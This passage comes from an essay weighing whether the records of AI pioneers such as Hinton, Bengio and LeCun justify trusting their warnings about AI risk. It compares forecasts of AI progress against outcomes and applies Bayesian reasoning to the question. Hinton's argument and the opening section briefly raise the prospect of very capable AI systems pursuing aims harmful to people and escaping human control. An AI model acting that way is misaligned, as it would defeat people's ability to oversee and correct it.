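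The record therefore can't show which side is right. Klein could ask Huang how he dared to disagree with Hinton, but Huang could have replied with the same question about LeCun. Armstrong and Sotala point out that when large numbers of experts with the same training reach opposite conclusions, something besides that training must explain the difference. Outsiders usually can't tell whose judgement is better.

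The two sides disagree partly because they picture different machines. LeCun thinks language models will not lead to human-level AI, and that engineers will build goals and limits into the models' successors from the start. Hinton thinks today's methods may already learn better than the brain, and he doubts that people will keep control of something smarter than themselves.

The disagreement is less reassuring than it might sound. Suppose someone trusts the three laureates equally and, for illustration, takes Hinton's and Bengio's estimates of the risk as 10% and LeCun's as zero. The average is 6.7%. Halving that because scientists are poor at such judgements still leaves more than 3%, which is an enormous risk for an outcome like extinction. Someone who ignores all three has no estimate, rather than an estimate of zero. To get close to Huang's figure, one has to trust the sceptics almost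 completely, and nothing in the pioneers' record justifies that.

### Conviction with reasons

The pioneers' defenders argue, with good reason, that the pioneers were unlike lucky gamblers, who can't explain why they picked a winner. The pioneers published their reasons, exposed them to hostile experts and kept improving their methods. Luck is a much less convincing explanation when someone is right for the reasons they gave.

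Bayes' rule can take this into account. If the original inputs stay the same, but only a fifth of the lucky winners are also right about why their idea worked, compared with two-thirds of the winners with insight, then the chance of being right for the right reasons is 1% without insight and 10% with it. The probability of insight then rises from 20% to 71%, instead of to 43%.

This reply supports LeCun's record more than Hinton's. The reasons LeCun and his colleagues gave in 1998 for preferring learned features are close to the reasons those features won. Hinton was right that networks could learn their own representations, but he spent decades looking for more brain-like learning methods and missed the importance of scale. That difference is a problem for anyone who cites the pioneers' record to support Hinton's warnings.

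The length of the pioneers' commitment is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because forty years of work on one idea is still only one bet.

The reasons given for a forecast can also be valuable whether or not it comes true. FT Alphaville defended the economist Nouriel Roubini on these grounds. In 2006 he warned the International Monetary Fund that a collapse in housing would spread through the financial system, and he explained how the parts of that system depended on one another. FT Alphaville thought his speech would have been worth hearing even if the recession had been milder than he expected.

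Armstrong and Sotala suggest judging the arguments behind non-experts' predictions separately from the people who made them. The reader imagines that someone else had made the argument, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, and asks whether it would be more or less convincing. Hinton's case for worry passes this test in part. He argues that many copies of a network can each learn from different data and then pool what they learn by sharing their weight changes, which brains can't do. That would be a good point if an unknown student had made it, and Hinton knows the subject as well as anyone. But his conclusion also requires that very capable systems would come to pursue aims harmful to people, and that people would fail to stop them. A career in neural networks gives him much less authority on those claims, so readers have to judge them by the supporting arguments and experiments.

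### How other forecasters have done

Anyone who discounts the pioneers' forecasts has to rely on someone else's, and most of the alternatives also have poor records. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts of the previous 18 months, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

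| Subject of the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
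| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 (OpenAI's computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof) |

The last forecast was about the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The researchers, who answered in December 2024, had given a median date about 28 years later. Todd did little better, giving a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Compared with these forecasts, Hinton's date of 2070 for human-level AI looks like an ordinary mistake for his profession.

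Some forecasts were accurate. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median forecasts for 2025 in one survey were mostly close. Respondents expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and the actual score was 40.7%. They made one large error, underestimating progress on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points.

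Some forecasters expected too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI overtaking people within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed it described. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Sceptics have also done badly. *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, by danluu, checked the claims of a widely cited critic of the industry. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% the next year.

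Todd's results undermine the case for trusting people with proven forecasting skill over the pioneers. Superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting geopolitics, and their skill didn't carry over to AI. Knowing the subject seems to have helped, which favours the pioneers, though few of them took part in such surveys.

But 18 months is a short test, and AI progress sped up during that time. As Lerch and colleagues showed, judging forecasters only on an extreme outcome favours those who habitually predict that kind of outcome. Leaders of AI companies nearly always predict fast progress, and they have money to raise and products to sell. Their forecasts did well because progress was fast. If it had stalled, they would have had the worst record.
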